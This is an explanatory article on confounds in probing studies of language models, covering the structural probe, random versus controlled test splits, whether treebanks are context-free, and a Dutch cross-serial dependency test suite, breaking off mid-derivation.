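# Confounds in probing studies: when a probe's test score reflects patterns in the data and not what the model has learned

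## What a probe is and what a high score can mean

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a neural network's internal activations. The network is usually a language model, which was trained to predict words in large amounts of text. The property is usually linguistic, such as a word's part of speech, the tense of a sentence, or which noun is the subject of which verb. The model was not given labels for these properties during training, so when a probe predicts the labels accurately on sentences it was not trained on, researchers often conclude that the model learned the property by itself.

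Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, dates the first probing studies to 2015. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, that probes are still among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent. The problem with probes is that they can score well by using a confound, a feature of the data that correlates with the property under study, instead of the property itself.

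### How a probing study runs

The researcher starts with a trained model and keeps its weights fixed. For each input sentence, every layer produces one vector (a list of numbers) per word. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model used in much of this literature, has 24 layers, and each vector holds 1,024 numbers. When the model splits a word into pieces, researchers usually average the pieces' vectors.

The labels come from a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. Probing studies often use two English treebanks. The most used part of the Penn Treebank is Wall Street Journal text, and the English Web Treebank has 16,622 sentences from sources such as blogs. The annotations relevant here are dependencies, grammatical links between two words such as a verb and its subject. The links in a sentence form a tree, and the distance between two words in the tree is the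 number of links on the path between them.

The distance between two words in a sentence can differ a lot from their distance in its syntax tree. John Hewitt's 2019 blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree. "Chef" is six positions from "was" but only one link away, because the chef was out of food.

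The researcher then trains the probe on one part of the treebank and scores it on another. For example, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, removed noisy sentences from the English Web Treebank, which left 11,827 for training, 1,851 for tuning and 1,869 for the test. The model's weights never change, so whatever the probe recovers on the test sentences must come from the activations and from what the probe itself learned in training, which is easy to forget. Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, the data that trained the model, and the data that trained and tested the probe, so a surprising score can come from any of these.

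### The structural probe

The standard example is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed to recover whole dependency trees. Write h_i for the activation vector of the i-th word. The probe is a single matrix B, which maps every activation vector into a space that usually has fewer dimensions. The probe's estimate of how far apart two words are in the tree is the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

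||B(h_i − h_j)||²

Training adjusts B so that these squared distances match the true tree distances as closely as possible. For a sentence of n words, the loss is the absolute difference between the true and predicted distances, summed over all pairs of words and divided by n². Dividing by n², the number of ordered pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating.

Squared distance fits trees well. If every link in a tree has length 1 and its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances also worked better in practice than unsquared ones.

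The researcher turns the distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is Prim's algorithm, which *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes. The algorithm starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between the tree and a new word. The score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the correct links that the tree contains.

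Take "Dogs chased the cat". The correct links are Dogs–chased, chased–cat and the–cat. Suppose that a model, call it A, has activations of only three numbers each (all the numbers in this example are invented):

- Dogs (0, 0, 3)
- chased (1, 0, 0)
- the (2, 1, 0)
- cat (1, 1, 3)

The third number separates nouns from other words. On the raw activations, the two closest pairs are Dogs–cat and chased–the, and neither is a correct link. Now let B drop the third number. Model B has the same activations, except that its activation for "the" is (1.6, 0.4, 0).

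| Pair | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance, model A | Squared distance, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs – chased | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs – the | 3 | 5 | 2.72 |
| Dogs – cat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| chased – the | 2 | 2 | 0.52 |
| chased – cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the – cat | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |

For model A, the tree starts at "Dogs". The nearest word is "chased", at distance 1. The shortest link to a new word is then chased–cat, at 1, followed by the–cat, also at 1. All three links are correct, so UUAS is 3/3, although the probe overestimates the distance from "Dogs" to "the". For model B, the first step is the same, but "the" is only 0.52 from "chased", so it joins next, and "cat" then attaches to "the" at 0.72. Dogs–chased and the–cat are correct but chased–the is not, so UUAS is 2/3.

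The training loss barely reflects the difference between the models, at 0.25 for model A and 0.255 for model B. Model B's tree links each word to the next, so anyone could draw it without looking at an activation, yet it still gets two thirds of the maximum score.

Simple baselines score lower on real text, but their scores are still substantial. Hewitt and Manning report that a left-to-right chain of words reaches a UUAS of 48.9 per cent on the Penn Treebank, because nearly half of all links join neighbours. Plain word vectors, without information about the surrounding sentence, reach 26.8, and adding a randomly initialised network layer on top of them raises this to 59.8. The best layer of BERT-large reaches 82.5. The probe needed for that score can be small, since Hewitt and Manning saw no further gain from mapping into more than 64 or 128 dimensions. With 64 dimensions, B contains 65,536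 numbers, against roughly 340 million in the model.

UUAS is undirected, so it does not measure whether a probe identifies which of two linked words governs the other. It is also unlabelled, which means that it does not distinguish subjects from objects. "Dogs chased the cat" and "The cat chased dogs" therefore have the same links. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, which they used to recover the directions.

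### Three claims from one score

What does 82.5 establish? People have drawn at least three claims from scores like it, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the information can be read from the activations. Hewitt's blog post states that a probe cannot settle whether a model learned a phenomenon, only whether the model encodes it "in a manner extractable by my probe". Given sensible baselines, a high score on held-out sentences supports this claim directly, at least for sentences of the same kind. A low score is only weak evidence against it, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for a linear map. Even this claim has a weaker and a stronger version. Barez and colleagues distinguish between properties that a probe can compute from the activations and properties that the activations encode. If the activations record word positions and the probe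 turns those positions into a passable tree, the tree is computable from the activations but not encoded in them.

A stronger claim is that the model has a rule that holds for new structures. "Has learned syntax" normally means something like this, because a grammatical rule covers sentences with unfamiliar words, lengths and arrangements. Testing this claim requires different kinds of sentences in the probe's training and test sets. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. The probes generalized widely, though accuracy was higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 14 per cent on average in the region of the sentence containing the violation and by 6.6 per cent in the final region. This is decent evidence that the probes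 detect something general as well as something specific to each phenomenon.

Other probes have failed the same kind of test. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict a language learner's proficiency from a text the learner wrote. The probes did well on texts from the collections used in training but failed on texts from other collections. The paper attributes the failure to the probes' reliance on the language and topic of the texts, which correlated with proficiency in the training data.

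A probe score cannot establish the further claim that the model uses the rule in its behaviour, for instance when it chooses between "was" and "were". The researcher trains the probe after the fact, and the probe plays no part in producing the model's output. Activations can contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which earlier layers produced and later layers do not use. In an experiment described in Belinkov's review, Elazar and colleagues tested for use by removing properties, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing a property that a probe could read very well did not always make the predictions much worse.

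Information that a probe detects may have effects inside a model without affecting its output. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, replaced the internal representation of one verb with that of another, for example "think" with "expect", and measured whether the probe's distances between other words changed. In 8 of 13 models, two such distances moved in opposite directions, as their linguistic theory predicts. So the information has effects inside the model, but they leave open the separate question of whether the model's output depends on it. More generally, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, still consider it unproven that models use the syntax the structural probe detects.

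Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds does not establish all three claims, because that information may not be what the probe was meant to find. For example, a model could choose between "was" and "were" based on the nearest noun. A probe for "the subject" would then pick up the nearest noun and score well on ordinary text, and an intervention on what the probe found would change the verb. The information would be readable and in use, but the model would still have no rule about subjects.

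### Rival explanations, and why a random split keeps them alive

Four rival explanations of a high score come up again and again in work on grammar.

- Memorised words: the probe may have learned from the training sentences which words tend to carry which labels or links, so that it needs only the identity of a word, which activations preserve well.
- Word meaning: dogs chase and cats get chased, so a probe can often guess who does what from what the words mean, without any grammar.
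- Word distance: a probe that mostly links close neighbours will be right much of the time, because so many correct links join neighbours.
- A narrow range of structures: if nearly all the sentences in the treebank follow a limited set of patterns, a method that covers only those patterns scores as well as one that covers the language.

A held-out test set guards against a probe that has memorised whole training sentences, but usually not against one that relies on a shortcut. Researchers usually make the test set by shuffling the treebank and setting a fraction aside, which gives both parts the same mix of words, meanings, distances and structures. Any shortcut that worked in training therefore works equally well in the test.

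Suppose that in 90 of every 100 sentences the noun nearest to the verb is its subject. A probe that always picks the nearest noun scores 90 per cent on a random test set. A probe that identifies the subject itself, with some noise, might also score 90. Testing on ten times as many sentences would make both scores more precise but would not separate them. The other ten sentences, where the nearest noun is not the subject, do separate them. On those, the first probe scores 0 and the second still scores about 90 per cent. A controlled test suite consists of such sentences, written or selected so that the property and the suspected cue point to different answers. Training on the original mix of sentences will not discourage the shortcut either, because the probe's loss rewards whatever predicts the labels in that mix.

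Random splits can overstate how well a probe does on new text. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect for seven language tasks, two of them probing tasks on BERT. In one, the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. On a random split of sentences from a corpus of books, the probe removed 81 per cent of the errors that guessing would make. On fresh samples from a different collection of books, it removed 45 per cent. With chance at 50 per cent, accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 72. In the other task, identifying which word from a list a sentence contains, the error reduction fell from 53 to 28 per cent. The researchers thought a user would expect the system to handle the text in both test sets.

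Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, found larger drops by dividing a single dataset differently. Their text classifier is effectively a probe, since it is a simple linear classifier on top of a sentence encoder with fixed weights. They compared random splits with splits that make the test examples unlike the training examples. On a set of questions sorted by type, accuracy fell by up to 36.1 points from 87.2 per cent.

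However, a different test set exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the cue that the probe relies on, so the researcher has to suspect a specific cue before choosing the test. For a dataset of film-review sentences, one of Larson and Shah's methods produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart almost perfectly, yet accuracy did not change. The two sets differed mainly in sentence length, and accuracy was about the same on short and long sentences.

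An existing treebank may be enough to test three of the four rival explanations. A researcher can use different words in the training and test sets, replace words with others that have a different meaning, or score distant links separately. The fourth explanation, a narrow range of structures, is harder to test. If a treebank has very few of the constructions that would distinguish a limited grammar from a fuller one, no split will put enough of them in the test set, and someone has to write new sentences.

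## Why context-free treebanks leave crossing dependencies untested

Crossing dependencies are a well-studied example of a structure that the usual treebanks lack. Two grammatical links cross when they overlap in the sentence but neither lies inside the other, and ordinary Dutch subordinate clauses can contain several such links. In *Discontinuous Constituency and BERT*, Kogkalidis and Wijnholds (2022) argue that researchers should not assume that findings about English carry over to other languages, partly because common test beds such as the Penn Treebank are "in themselves context-free". The claim that these test beds are context-free depends on formal language theory and on how people prepare treebanks for use, and it is only partly right.

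### Nested and crossing links

A context-free grammar is a finite set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols or words, regardless of what stands around it. Two rules are enough for a small example, with S for a clause, N for a noun phrase and V for a verb:

- S → N S V
- S → N V

Starting from S, the first rule gives N S V. Applying it again to the inner S gives N N S V V, and applying the second rule then gives N N N V V V. Each step adds one noun and one verb, and everything added later goes between them. The first noun therefore belongs with the last verb, the second noun with the second-to-last verb, and so on, so the links are nested like pairs of brackets.

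German subordinate clauses follow this pattern, but Dutch ones do not. Here is the same clause in three languages, with matching numbers for each verb and its subject:

| Language | Clause | Order |
|---|---|---|
| English | that Jan sees Marie teach the children to cycle | N1 V1 N2 V2 N3 V3 |
| German | dass Jan Marie die Kinder radeln lehren sieht | N1 N2 N3 V3 V2 V1 |
| Dutch | dat Jan Marie de kinderen ziet leren fietsen | N1 N2 N3 V1 V2 V3 |

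Translated word for word, the German clause is "that Jan Marie the children cycle teach sees" and the Dutch one is "that Jan Marie the children sees teach cycle". If you draw a line from each verb to its subject, the German lines nest inside one another, while each Dutch line crosses the other two. Linguists call the Dutch pattern cross-serial. *The cross-serial dependency construction*, a short online account, traces it to a class of verbs that includes "helpen" (help) and "laten" (let). When one of these verbs heads a subordinate clause, the verb it governs must come to its right. The governed verb can belong to the same class, so in principle the chain can continue without limit.

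The two rules above produce the right sequence for Dutch, three nouns and then three verbs, but they link Jan to "fietsen", as if Jan were the one cycling. A context-free grammar can get a fixed number of crossing links right with a separate rule for each length, such as one that produces three nouns and three verbs together, another for four of each, and so on. But it has only finitely many rules, so beyond some length it has no rule that applies.

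Slightly stronger grammars solve the problem by letting one symbol stand for two separate pieces of text. Such a grammar can build the Dutch clause from the inside out, with the nouns in one piece and the verbs in the other:

1. (de kinderen, fietsen)
2. (Marie de kinderen, leren fietsen)
3. (Jan Marie de kinderen, ziet leren fietsen)

Each step puts a new noun at the front of the first piece and its verb at the front of the second, and a final rule joins the two pieces. The same rule works however long the clause gets. Grammars of this strength are mildly context-sensitive, a class that Aravind Joshi proposed in 1985 as just powerful enough for natural language. Parsing with them takes longer, but not hopelessly longer. In *Data-oriented parsing with discontinuous constituents and function tags*, van Cranenburgh, Scha and Bod (2016) give the worst-case parsing time, after a standard simplification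 of the rules, as proportional to n^(3φ), where n is the number of words and φ is the largest number of pieces that a symbol can stand for. The time is therefore proportional to n³ for a context-free grammar, where φ is 1, and to n⁶ for the Dutch pairs, where φ is 2.

### The argument over Dutch

In 1976 the linguist Riny Huybregts argued that no context-free grammar can describe Dutch, because of its crossing dependencies. *Cross-Serial Dependencies in Dutch* (Bresnan, Kaplan and colleagues, 1982) showed that Dutch is weakly but not strongly context-free. A language is weakly context-free if some context-free grammar generates exactly its sentences, taken as sequences of words, and strongly context-free if such a grammar also gives every sentence its correct structure.

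Huybregts's argument fails as a claim about sequences of words. In the textbook example of a language that no context-free grammar can generate, each sentence is a sequence of words followed by an exact copy of it. Dutch clauses look similar, but their verbs do not have to match the nouns in any visible way, except that the first verb agrees with the first noun in person and number and the last verb determines which objects have to come before it. Otherwise, the nouns can change places with each other, and so can the verbs. "Dat Jan Marie Piet de kinderen zag helpen laten zwemmen" means that Jan saw Marie help Piet make the children swim. Swapping "Piet" and "de kinderen" gives another grammatical clause, in which Marie helps the children make Piet swim.

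So the words alone do not show who does what. Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018), in *Parsing Beyond CFG*, reduce the Dutch pattern to roughly k nouns followed by k verbs, which the two rules given earlier can generate. Bresnan and colleagues wrote a context-free grammar for the Dutch clauses, with extra rules for agreement. It generates the correct sentence "dat Jan Piet de kinderen zag helpen zwemmen" (that Jan saw Piet help the children swim), but its tree wrongly pairs "de kinderen" (the children) with "zag" (saw) and "Jan" with "zwemmen" (swim).

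In *Natural and Context-Free Languages*, Pullum and Gazdar also built a grammar of this sort, and they said explicitly that they did not offer its trees as an analysis of Dutch. The grammar generates a clause meaning that Jan will let Marie see Arabic write Pieter. They count that clause as grammatical but silly, since it would be fine if someone were called Arabic and a writing system were called Pieter.

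Bresnan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about structures. They first worked out the correct trees, mainly from which word groups Dutch speakers can join with "en" (and). Speakers can join "leren zwemmen" (teach to swim) with "helpen lopen" (help to run), but can hardly join "zag leren" (saw teach) with "liet helpen" (made help). This suggests that the later verbs form a unit without the first one. Similar tests on the nouns led to a tree with two main branches below the first noun, one for the remaining nouns and one for the verbs. The two branches must be equally deep.

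The proof then uses the fact that in every sufficiently tall tree of a context-free grammar, some middle section can repeat any number of times and the result is still a tree of that grammar. In a tall Dutch tree, that section must lie either in the noun branch or in the verb branch. Repeating it deepens only that branch, so the clause has too many nouns or too many verbs and is ungrammatical. No context-free grammar can therefore generate all and only the correct Dutch trees, which means that Dutch is not strongly context-free.

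This proof depends on the linguistic case for its trees, and other linguists soon proposed different trees. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, lists three alternatives, all of which still go beyond context-free grammars in the strong sense. Shieber's own argument avoids tree structures by using Swiss German, which has the crossing order and also marks case on nouns. The verb "hälfe" (help) takes a dative object, and "laa" (let) takes an accusative one. Speakers accept "mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche" (we let the children help Hans paint the house), where "em Hans" is dative, but reject the clause if it has the accusative "de Hans" instead.

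In a Swiss German clause with m accusative nouns followed by n dative nouns, and then the verbs in the same order, the verbs must include m that take the accusative and n that take the dative. A context-free grammar can match either pair of numbers, but it cannot match both for every m and n, because the two matchings cross. If a language is context-free, the set of its clauses that fit a simple template like this one is also context-free. So Swiss German as a whole is not even weakly context-free. Shieber's data came from four speakers, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on the vast majority, though he admits this was not a controlled experiment.

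Language models learn from sequences of words, so the difference between Dutch and Swiss German matters for them. A model trained on Swiss German will predict wrong case forms if it doesn't track the crossing links. A model trained on Dutch can predict grammatical clauses without tracking most of them, and its predictions get worse only where the pairing affects which words make sense. Models may therefore learn less about crossing links from Dutch text than one would expect from how often the links occur. A probe's labels, however, are structures, so the strong sense is the relevant one for probing.

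### Whether the Penn Treebank is context-free

Every treebank is a finite list of sentences, and any finite list is weakly context-free because a grammar can have one rule per sentence. The claim that the Penn Treebank is context-free therefore has to be about its trees, namely that every phrase in them is an unbroken stretch of words.

For their claim, Kogkalidis and Wijnholds cite Klein and Manning's *Parsing with Treebank Grammars*, a 2001 study of parsing speed. Klein and Manning took the Wall Street Journal trees and removed the marks that connect a displaced phrase to the place where it belongs. They then read a context-free grammar off the trees by turning each node and the nodes immediately below it into a rule, and measured the time and memory needed to parse sentences from the same treebank. Every sentence was guaranteed at least one parse because the grammar came from the same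 trees. The study therefore shows that the treebank is context-free once those marks are removed, but it does not test whether English or the original annotation is context-free.

The Penn Treebank uses those marks to record discontinuous phrases, which consist of two or more separate pieces. Evang and Kallmeyer (2011), in *PLCFRS Parsing of English Discontinuous Constituents*, give the example "Areas of the factory were particularly dusty where the crocidolite was used". The clause beginning with "where" describes the areas, but "were particularly dusty" separates the two. The treebank attaches the clause elsewhere in the tree, puts an invisible placeholder called a trace where the clause would normally go, and gives the clause and the trace the same index. Context-free grammars can't handle the indices, and traces make parsing much harder, so researchers usually delete both before they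 train a parser.

Evang and Kallmeyer instead moved each displaced phrase back to its trace and let the branches of the tree cross. Afterward, 9,790 of the 49,208 trees (about 20 per cent) contained at least one discontinuous phrase. In 8,996 of these trees, no phrase had more than one gap. The other 794 had phrases with two gaps, nearly always because a quotation surrounded the words that introduce it. In another 7,397 trees, moving a phrase back created no gap, as happens with most question words that serve as subjects.

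For comparison, they report that about 30 per cent of sentences are discontinuous in two German treebanks, Negra and Tiger. *Discontinuous Constituency Parsing with a Stack-Free Transition System and a Dynamic Oracle* (2019) notes that annotators marked discontinuous phrases in these treebanks from the start. German therefore has more discontinuity than English, but the gap is smaller than descriptions of the English treebank as context-free suggest. Counting grammar rules gives a lower figure than counting sentences, since one discontinuous phrase makes the whole sentence count. In Tiger, van Cranenburgh and colleagues found that only around 6.5 per cent of rule uses involved a discontinuous symbol.

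Dutch annotators also mark discontinuous phrases directly. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues used two Dutch treebanks, with 65,200 sentences from the written Lassy collection and 74,277 from a corpus of speech. In their example, "Dat werkwoord had ze zelf uitgevonden" (that verb she had invented herself), "dat werkwoord" and "uitgevonden" belong to one phrase. They also extracted grammars from the treebanks and measured the grammars' complexity. Worst-case parsing time grew with the ninth power of sentence length for both Negra and the English treebank with its traces restored. It grew with the tenth power for Tiger and the twelfth for Lassy, but only because of a handful of odd sentences. Without those, both fell to the ninth power, so by this measure English is no simpler than German or Dutch.

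A discontinuous phrase does not always produce crossing dependencies. In "What should I do?", an example Evang and Kallmeyer also use, "what" and "do" form a phrase with a gap. If "do" governs the other three words, as it does in some dependency schemes, no dependencies cross. Many English questions and relative clauses work the same way, so 20 per cent overstates how often English would have crossing dependencies.

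Researchers usually convert the Penn Treebank's phrase trees to dependencies automatically, which removes any crossing dependencies. *Unlexicalized Transition-based Discontinuous Constituency Parsing* (2019), for example, took its dependency labels from a version made with the Stanford Parser. Such a converter chooses one head word in each phrase and links the rest of the phrase to it. If the original phrases have no gaps, the resulting links cannot cross, so a probe that uses them has no crossing dependencies in its training or test data.

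Kogkalidis and Wijnholds are therefore wrong about the Penn Treebank's original annotation, though right about the version most people use. Their practical point holds for both. Discontinuities in English come mostly from questions, relative clauses, fronted phrases and postponed modifiers. They usually involve a single gap, whereas the Dutch construction can add a new crossing link with every verb.

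Replacing an English treebank with a Dutch one would not be enough to fix this. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues also tried splitting each discontinuous phrase into separately labelled pieces, such as "Wake" and "up" in "Wake your friend up", and parsing with an ordinary context-free grammar. They could convert the trees in all their treebanks, including the Dutch ones, into this form and back without ambiguity. Real text also seldom contains deep nesting. They cite a corpus study by Fred Karlsson that found clauses nested in the middle of other clauses only up to depth three in writing and two in speech. Anyone who wants many long chains of crossing dependencies has to construct them, as Kogkalidis and Wijnholds did for their Dutch test suite.

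### Three nouns and three verbs

A small calculation shows what a test without crossing links misses. Take the clause about Jan, Marie and the children, and ask for the subject of each verb. Here are three rules that a probe might follow:

- Nearest noun: choose the closest noun before the verb.
- Nested pairing: go through the verbs from left to right and give each one the most recent noun that no verb has taken yet.
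- Crossing pairing: go through the verbs from left to right and give each one the earliest noun that no verb has taken yet.

In the Dutch clause, the nearest-noun rule picks the children for all three verbs. This is right for "fietsen" and wrong for "ziet" and "leren". Nested pairing gives the children to "ziet", Marie to "leren" and Jan to "fietsen", so only "leren" is right. Both rules therefore get one verb in three right, which is also what random guessing would average. The scores for all three word orders are as follows:

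| Rule | English order | German order | Dutch order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest noun | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Nested pairing | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Crossing pairing | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

All the rules give the correct subjects in the English clause, because each subject stands right before its verb. In the German clause, the nearest-noun rule fails, but nested pairing still gets every subject right. If a test set contained only these two orders, a probe that had learned nested pairing would score perfectly, as if it could find subjects in any word order.

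A probe's scores on the individual verbs of the Dutch clause show which wrong rule it follows, though its average score does not. The nearest-noun rule gets the last verb right, and nested pairing the middle one. Changing the length of the clause also distinguishes the two rules. With two or four nouns and as many verbs, nested pairing has no middle pair to get right by luck, so it scores zero, well below chance. The nearest-noun rule still gets the last verb right, so it scores a half or a quarter.

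An average over a treebank can also hide this kind of failure, because most links in the treebank are easy. In parsing research, *Discontinuous Constituency Parsing with a Stack-Free Transition System and a Dynamic Oracle* reports one score for all phrases and another for discontinuous phrases alone. Probing studies could expose such failures in the same way by scoring crossing links separately, if their test data contain any.

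### What success on nested data is worth

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds worry that context-free test data make it hard to distinguish real syntactic generalization from "arbitrating pattern extraction". Success on such data can still require more than a shallow rule. The German clause is context-free, yet the nearest-noun rule gets only one of its three verbs right. Getting all three right requires some record of the unmatched nouns and their order, which is a hierarchical structure in the ordinary sense.

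English has such nesting too. In "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", the dog chased, the cat bit and the rat died, so the order is the same as in German. Few people can follow that sentence easily, but milder cases are common. In Hewitt's sentence about the chef who ran to the store, a probe that connects "was" to "chef" must be using something better than the distance between words. Unlimited nesting is already demanding in theory. Bresnan and colleagues start from Noam Chomsky's argument that finite-state grammars, which have only a fixed number of internal states, are too weak for natural languages. Context-free grammars are the next more powerful class.

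A good score on well-designed nested data can therefore count as evidence of hierarchy, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle patterns that nested pairing gets wrong. Suppose one model represents only nested links and another represents both nested and crossing links. A probe could score perfectly on both models with any context-free test set, however large. The same problem arises when the nearest noun is also the subject.

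Crossing data have their own weakness, which is that a probe can match verbs to nouns by counting, without a tree. The crossing rule in the table matches the first verb with the first noun, the second with the second, and so on. If a probe can read word positions from the activations, it could learn this rule from Dutch clauses of the right form. A high score on crossing clauses alone would then be no better evidence that the model has learned grammar than a high score on nested ones. Success by the same probe on both orders is more convincing, because none of the three rules gets full marks in every column.

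No finite set of Dutch clauses could show that a model has a mildly context-sensitive grammar. Shieber concedes that if crossing stopped at some fixed depth, even at a hundred clauses, the language would be context-free. He rejects such a limit for human languages because the same reasoning would make every language finite. That is a sensible position for a theory of what speakers know, but test sets are finite. Crossing clauses can measure whether nouns and verbs are paired correctly at the depths the clauses reach, which a context-free treebank does not measure.

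### How far the evidence rests on English

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles, with 3,074 results, on what transformer language models know about syntax. The review covered work up to July 2025. Transformers are the type of network that BERT and nearly all current language models use. Of the articles, 69 per cent tested only English, and 91 per cent included English. BERT accounts for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58 per cent. Waldis and colleagues, who surveyed probing research for the 2024 Holmes benchmark of linguistic knowledge, had already pointed out this concentration on BERT.

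These percentages cover studies of both model behaviour and internal mechanisms, not probing alone. Graichen and colleagues looked at 147 probing studies and found that 85 per cent reported recovering syntactic information from the model. They suspect that this is partly because journals and conferences prefer positive results. The narrow choice of languages also limits what the figure shows. English data can include discontinuous phrases if someone restores the traces, but they cannot include Dutch verb clusters. An 85 per cent success rate, mostly on English, is consistent with models that pair words only in nested order.

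More languages would help, but their scores are hard to compare. Graichen and colleagues also analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from 113 languages. They sorted the languages by how many digital resources they have, and accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up the scale. A lower score in another language may therefore reflect a weaker model as much as harder syntax, so it is risky to compare a score on Dutch crossing clauses directly with one on the Penn Treebank. A fairer comparison would keep the model and language the same and change only the sentence structure. Non-English material also appears to be scarce, since only about 30 of the 337 articles in the review left out English.

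## How the Dutch test suite was built

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds wrote two small grammars that generate Dutch sentences together with the correct subject of every verb they test. One grammar covers control verbs, where the choice of verb decides who does the later action, and the other covers verb raising, where word order alone decides it. The researchers trained a probe to find subjects in ordinary Dutch text, then measured how often it found them in the generated sentences.

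### Control verbs

A control verb, such as "promise" or "ask", can take an infinitive that has no subject of its own. Listeners fill in the subject from elsewhere in the sentence, and the control verb tells them where to look. Compare two sentences that differ in one word:

- De student belooft de docent te studeren (the student promises the teacher to study).
- De student vraagt de docent te studeren (the student asks the teacher to study).

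In the first sentence the student will study, and in the second the teacher will. Linguists call "beloven" (promise) a subject-control verb and "vragen" (ask) an object-control verb. The word order is the same in both sentences, so no rule based on order or distance can get both right.

The sentences get harder when they contain more verbs. "De docent vraagt de hond de student de oefeningen te laten doen" means the teacher asks the dog to let the student do the exercises. The dog does the letting because of "vraagt" (asks), but the student does the exercises because of "laten" (let). A control verb can also appear inside the complement of another, as in "de docent vraagt de hond de student te beloven de oefeningen te eten" (the teacher asks the dog to promise the student to eat the exercises). The dog makes the promise and has to eat the exercises. If you replace "beloven" (promise) with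 "vragen" (ask), the student has to eat them.

That replacement also changes whether the links between verbs and their subjects cross. With "beloven", the dog is the subject of both infinitives, and no links cross. With "vragen", the link from the dog to "vragen" crosses the link from the student to "eten". A low score on control sentences could therefore mean that the model has trouble with crossing links, or that it doesn't represent whether a verb's subject or its object is the subject of the infinitive that depends on it.

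A high score would be ambiguous too. The probe is trained on labelled Dutch sentences, some of which may contain the same control verbs as the test suite. It could learn from those labels that the subject of "beloven" is also the understood subject of the embedded verb, even if the model itself never learned this.

### Verb raising

In verb raising, an infinitive attaches to the verb that governs it, and the verbs form a cluster at the end of the clause. The infinitives are bare, without "te" (to), and each has a subject of its own in the sentence. This is the construction in the clause about Jan, Marie and the cycling children. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds use main clauses instead, for example:

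"De docent ziet de hond de student de eend de oefeningen helpen leren eten."

After "de docent ziet" (the teacher sees) come the nouns for dog, student, duck and exercises, and then the verbs for help, teach and eat. The teacher therefore sees the dog helping the student, who is teaching the duck to eat the exercises. If "helpen" (help) and "leren" (teach) swap places, the dog teaches and the student helps, but the dog is still the subject of the first of the three verbs and the student is still the subject of the second. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds treat this construction as a test of syntax alone because the choice of verb never changes which position a subject comes from.

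Knowledge of individual verbs still matters for recognising these clusters. *Constraint-Based Categorial Grammar* explains that whether a Dutch verb forms them depends on the verb. "Willen" (want) requires the crossing order, while "zich voornemen" (plan) requires its infinitive to follow it. A model needs to recognise a cluster before it can pair the nouns and verbs correctly, though the missing "te" is a strong clue.

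### Rules over tuples of strings

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds generated both constructions with multiple context-free grammars, which are mildly context-sensitive. In these grammars, a symbol can stand for an ordered list of strings that may end up in different parts of the sentence. The length of the list is fixed for each symbol, and the two Dutch grammars need only single strings and pairs. According to *Multiple Context-Free Tree Grammars* (2017), two groups introduced this type of grammar independently, and the second called it a linear context-free rewriting system, a name that is also common in parsing research.

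The rules are easiest to read from right to left, as instructions for building larger pieces from smaller ones. Clark (2014), in *An introduction to multiple context free grammars for linguists*, gives this example of a rule over pairs:

N(au, bv) ← N(u, v)

If (u, v) is an N, then so is (au, bv). Starting from (a, b), this rule gives (aa, bb) and then (aaa, bbb), and a final rule joins the two strings into one. Each a is linked to the b in the same position, so the links cross. The context-free rule S(awb) ← S(w) produces the same strings with nested links.

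A rule must use each string on its right-hand side exactly once on its left-hand side, so it can rearrange and join strings but cannot copy or drop any. Rules depend only on the symbols they combine, not on the rest of the sentence. As Clark points out, swapping one part of a derivation for another with the same symbol at its top therefore gives a valid derivation. This is useful for generating test sentences, because any noun phrase can fill any noun-phrase slot without affecting the rest of the structure.

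### Deriving a raising sentence

The verb-raising grammar has four rules. In these rules, S is a sentence, PREF is a fixed opening such as "de docent ziet", SUB is the embedded clause and NP is a noun phrase. RV is a raising verb, and INF is an infinitive, either intransitive (iv) or transitive (tv).

- B1: S(x y₁ y₂) ← PREF(x) SUB(y₁, y₂)
- B2: SUB(x, y) ← NP(x) INF_iv(y)
- B3: SUB(x y, z) ← NP(x) NP(y) INF_tv(z)
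- B4: SUB(x z, y u) ← NP(x) RV(y) SUB(z, u)

SUB is the only symbol that stands for a pair. Its first string collects the nouns and its second the verbs. The sentence about the dog, the student and the duck takes four steps:

| Step | Rule | Nouns | Verbs | New link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B3 | de eend de oefeningen | eten | de eend – eten |
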